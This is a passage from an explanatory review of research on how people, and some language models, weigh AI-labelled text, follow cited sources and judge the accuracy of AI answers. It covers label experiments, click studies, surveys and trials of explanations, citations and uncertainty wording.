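| Altay and Gilardi, second | 3,003 | Yes | −2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 | No | −4% |
| Li and Yang | 800 | Yes | About 0% |
| Lin and Zhang | 433 | Yes | −5% for true posts, about +18% for false ones |

These figures can't directly show whether the discount is appropriate. In the experiments with both kinds of text, half of the items are false, and the label is unrelated to which ones. A labelled claim is therefore as likely to be true as an unlabelled one, and a participant who knew this would be wrong to discount it because of the label. But participants don't know how the researchers chose the items, and they bring expectations from outside the experiment, where labelled text may well be less accurate.

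We can roughly estimate what those expectations would have to be by treating a 4% fall on the scale as four percentage points of belief. If 90% of the claims in comparable unlabelled text are true, a four-point discount is right when 86% of the claims in labelled text are true. The resulting error rate of 14% is plausible for some machine-written text, but far too high or too low for much of the rest.

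Readers who lower their belief by the same amount for all labelled text will misjudge some of it. In the previous section's example, descriptions with the same label had error rates from 0.4% to 20%. If human-written descriptions had an error rate of 5%, readers should believe the best group about 5 points more than human writing, and the worst group 15 points less. Lowering belief by 4 points for both would mean trusting the best group too little and the worst group too much.

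None of the experiments that used both true and false text found that an AI label improved discernment. If the label had made participants read more carefully, belief in false items should have fallen more than belief in true ones, and there is no sign that it did. This conclusion doesn't depend on how accurate labelled text is outside the experiments.

Another interpretation is that readers respond sensibly when labels are explained. They discounted headlines that AI had written in full but didn't measurably discount those it had only polished. This difference is reasonable, because a journalist who writes the article has more chance to catch a mistake. Whether the size of the discount is right depends on how often each kind of article is wrong, which the definitions didn't include.

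A better experiment would make the label informative. Researchers could give two groups labelled text, with 5% of the claims false for one group and 30% for the other, and let both check some answers as they go. If readers adjust well, the second group should end up trusting the text much less than the first. A simpler version would print a measured error rate on the label and vary the number. None of the experiments described here did either, so they show how people react to the words "AI-generated" but not whether people could learn how much weight to give them.

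### When the reader is a language model

Language models also read text with a stated source, for example when they grade answers or summarise search results. Researchers can test them in the same way, by changing the stated author and keeping the words the same. Germani and Spitale did this in 2025 with four models and 4,800 short statements on social, political and health topics. When the statements had no stated author, the models mostly gave similar agreement ratings. When the same statements were attributed to a Chinese person, all four models, including one made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave lower agreement ratings. Most of the models also gave slightly lower ratings to statements attributed to another AI.

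These ratings measure agreement with opinions and arguments, so they show that the models discounted text because of its label, but not whether this made them any better at telling true from false. A model that grades other models' work could avoid this discounting if it isn't told who wrote the work.

Labels can also appear in training text, which a model learns from instead of judging. In 2023, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the effect of such labels by teaching models made-up names for famous people. Each definition carried one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag agreed with the questions and answers in the rest of the training material, and definitions with the other tag didn't. The researchers then trained the models on new definitions with the same tags. When answering questions, the models relied more on the new definitions with the reliable tag, although nobody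 had told them what either tag meant.

The models had seen a long series of examples in which the label corresponded to accuracy, and the people in the label experiments had not. The result doesn't show that a model would ignore a document just because it began with the words "the following is false". The tags worked because they corresponded to accuracy in training, and a warning in ordinary language might not have done so.

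## Whether readers check what they are given

The label experiments mostly measured what people said they believed, which can differ from what they do. Someone may rate a labelled article as slightly less accurate and still copy a figure from it without checking it. In the 17 countries that University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers for both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, even as their reported trust in it for work fell.

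### How often people follow the sources

Google puts an AI-written summary with links to its sources above the ordinary results of many searches. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 American adults let researchers record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different searches, and 18% of these produced a summary, typically about 67 words long.

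| What people did next | Pages with a summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches, and people might click less after such searches anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusted the same records for the form of the search and for differences between people. People still clicked on results less often, and ended their sessions more often, when a summary appeared.

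The 1% figure may be somewhat too low. Pew's researchers reran the searches in April to see which sources the summaries cited, and counted only the first three cited sources. A click on a source that had dropped out of the summary by then wouldn't be counted.

An experiment on desktop Chrome users, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), gives better evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicking. PPC Land reports that among the 1,065 users, when a summary appeared, clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8% and searches without any click rose by 34.5%.

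People follow sources much more often in some settings. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's archive in late 2024. A randomly chosen group saw an AI answer, with links to up to five articles, above the usual results. The share of searches that led to a click on a cited article was 14 percentage points higher in that group than among the other readers, and the share that led to a click on an ordinary result was 21 points lower. These readers were on a newspaper's website, probably looking for something to read, so many of the clicks may have had little to do with checking the answer.

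People visit other websites less often from ChatGPT than from Google. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used records of American desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit to an outside website from it in those ten months. But people also use ChatGPT for tasks that need no source, such as drafting an email, and it answers some questions without searching the web. The rate for Google is at least twice Pew's, so these figures depend heavily on how researchers identify a click.

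### Why few clicks don't prove misplaced trust

Readers may ignore the sources because they already know enough to judge the answer, or because they don't believe it and have given up. Checking may also be more trouble than a mistake would be, by the rule given earlier. Some people check by searching again, which Pew doesn't record as following a source.

In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft had trained judges review video recordings and activity records of search sessions to separate successful searches from failed ones. The judges rated 53.2% of the 1,895 searches without a click as successful, and 6.5% of the 5,009 searches with a click as unsuccessful. The sample deliberately included extra sessions that are hard to interpret, so these aren't rates for ordinary searches. The judges assessed whether users seemed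 to have found what they wanted, not whether it was true, so a search could count as a success if the user believed a false answer and left satisfied.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives some reason to doubt that satisfaction explains all the missing clicks. They report in ProMarket that the summaries did not measurably improve how easily people felt they had found information, as measured by a survey afterwards.

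The click records limit how many errors readers could catch by following sources, though they can't show whether any particular reader was too trusting. Suppose 5% of summaries contain an important error, and readers open a source for 1% of all summaries. If they choose those summaries at random, they will open a source for only 1% of the faulty ones. Even if every click were on a faulty summary, readers would still leave four out of five faulty summaries unchecked.

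Studies of people who have a reason to check are more revealing. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students clicked only about 12% of the time and held the pointer over a reference about 22% of the time. They still rated their satisfaction with most of the systems above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, and the students may have already known some of the answers. But their task was to judge accuracy, so it is harder to argue that they had no need to check.

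### Checking in conversations with Claude

Search records show where people went, but not whether they questioned an answer. AI companies can look for this in conversations with their own products. For Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), the company used a Claude model to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced something like a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users behaved differently in those conversations:

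| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced such work |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

People gave more instructions but visibly checked less. Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished if it looks finished. It also acknowledges that the tasks may differ, since someone designing a web page has fewer facts to check than someone asking about the law. Users may also have checked the work outside the conversation, where Anthropic couldn't see it, for example by running a program or showing a draft to a colleague. The logs of coding sessions described earlier also omit such checks, because they contain only the objections that developers typed.

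The sample probably overstates how common checking is, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges and so left out people who took the first answer and stopped there. Within the sample, users who built on earlier answers were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't. But longer conversations also give users more chances to question it, so this difference doesn't show that continuing a conversation makes people more critical.

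Anthropic sells Claude and benefits if customers think skilled users can deal with the model's mistakes. The report ends with advice on becoming such a user. The conversations are private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Still, the finding that users check polished work less is unflattering to Anthropic, so commercial interest is less likely to have produced it.

### What workers report

A University of Melbourne and KPMG survey covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Of those who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it (24% rarely and 42% at least sometimes), and 56% reported making mistakes in their work because of AI.

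The 66% can't be compared directly with Pew's 1%, because the survey figure is a share of people and the browsing figure is a share of visits to a page. Suppose each of 100 workers uses AI 200 times a year and skips the check twice. All 100 could truthfully report having relied on unchecked output, although together they checked 99% of it. Conversely, a worker who reads every answer critically but never opens a source could report always evaluating the output, but would look like a non-checker in browsing records.

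The 42% is more informative than the 66% because it leaves out people who rarely skip the check. It may still be too low. The survey was anonymous, but according to its report, people may have understated behaviour that reflects badly on them. On average, only about half of the employees said they regularly engage critically with AI. The survey and the browsing records both suggest that unchecked use is common, but neither shows how often people fail to check something important.

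### Longer explanations and irrelevant citations

Readers who don't check have to judge an answer by how it looks. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effect of length by showing people answers from three older models and asking them to estimate the chance that each was right. Some saw long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others saw short ones of 24 to 34 words. A third version had no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

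Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, participants rated the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with a single sentence. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between 54% and 57% could be due to chance. The questions were hard and few participants had specialist knowledge, so experts might make better use of the extra detail.

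Citations can also raise trust without making an answer more accurate. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five, which the researchers added after the model had written the answer. The links led either to web pages found by searching for the answer's text or to pages chosen at random from other people's questions.

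Answers with citations got higher ratings, and five citations had no clear advantage over one. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Their analysis treats every rating as independent, although each person gave ten, so the results are less certain than the published significance levels suggest. The study also didn't record which answers were correct, so it can't show whether citations affected how well people told correct answers from incorrect ones.

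Participants checked 9.8% of the answers with citations, meaning they held the pointer over a citation to see its web address. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. They may have checked because they already distrusted the answer, or become distrustful after seeing an irrelevant address. Answers with random citations averaged 7.55 when participants had checked them, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. This suggests that checking could remove the undeserved advantage that random citations give an answer.

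### Sources that readers can open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effects separately for correct and incorrect answers. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer attributed to an imaginary AI system called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

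| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap | Minutes spent (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 1.05 / 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 1.08 / 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 1.24 / 1.39 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 1.30 / 1.44 |

The gap is how much more often people accepted right answers than wrong ones, so it measures discernment by what they did. It starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which made Theta's wrong answers sound more plausible than its right ones.

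Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but the study doesn't report a significant difference between the two increases. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, and this difference was significant.

When answers came without an explanation, sources added about 11 seconds to the time spent on a question if Theta was right and 30 seconds if it was wrong. Over 100 questions, half of which Theta answered wrong, that is about 35 extra minutes for eight more correct answers, or roughly four minutes each. The extra time would be worthwhile for a medical question but not for a pub quiz.

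The best choice also depends on how accurate the system is. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, explanations alone would lead to more correct answers than sources alone once the system was right more than about 75% of the time. The benefit of accepting more right answers would then outweigh the harm of accepting more wrong ones. Showing both gave slightly better results than explanations alone, whether Theta was right or wrong.

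Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and people clicked in only 26% of the cases where sources were available. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud to the researchers, and they clicked in 64% of such cases. Being watched may have made them more careful, so a laboratory study of this kind could greatly overstate how often people check in private.

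Participants who clicked on a source rejected 37.0% of wrong answers and accepted the other 63%, while those who had sources but didn't click rejected 24.2%. Those who clicked took about twice as long (2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1). Clicking may not explain the whole difference in rejection rates, because careful people may be more likely both to click and to answer correctly.

The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted Theta's mistakes. Opening a source would be far less useful if the AI system had copied its mistake from it.

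### Contradictions in an explanation

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves by including evidence against the answer. For example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, making Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

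This is weaker evidence than the result for sources. The contradictions arose naturally in three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have rejected right answers for that reason. The explanations were also short, and a reader could easily miss a contradiction between two pages of a long report.

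### Marked uncertainty

A model's answer can also include a statement of confidence. In Steyvers's experiments, people were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure", even though the wording was unrelated to how likely the answer was to be right.

The models' internal confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75–78% of the time, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59–60% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues then looked at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer the model gave a low probability. People told right answers from wrong ones better in these cases, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy. However, the researchers selected these cases afterwards and didn't test matched wording on a new group.

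Matched wording improved participants' judgements, but it didn't make them more accurate when they chose their own answers to multiple-choice questions. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's own answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't give readers a better one, but it could be more useful to someone who can look things up, because it shows which answers to check first.

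### Which aids improve discernment

An aid can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it differs noticeably between them. The length of an explanation and the presence of citations can be the same for both, so they mainly change how much people trust everything they read. Accurate sources do differ, because they agree with right answers and conflict with wrong ones. Uncertainty wording also differs, but only if it is based on a confidence score that predicts accuracy well. Contradictions reduce trust in wrong answers, but it is unclear whether they help readers tell the two apart.

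Of these aids, sources have the strongest evidence behind them, because Kim and colleagues assigned them at random and measured their effect both when answers were right and when they were wrong. But the evidence is from a single experiment with 12 questions, and people who had sources still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. Part of the problem is that readers have to open a source to find out that it contradicts the answer. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation and automatically highlighting contradictions, but they didn't test either idea.
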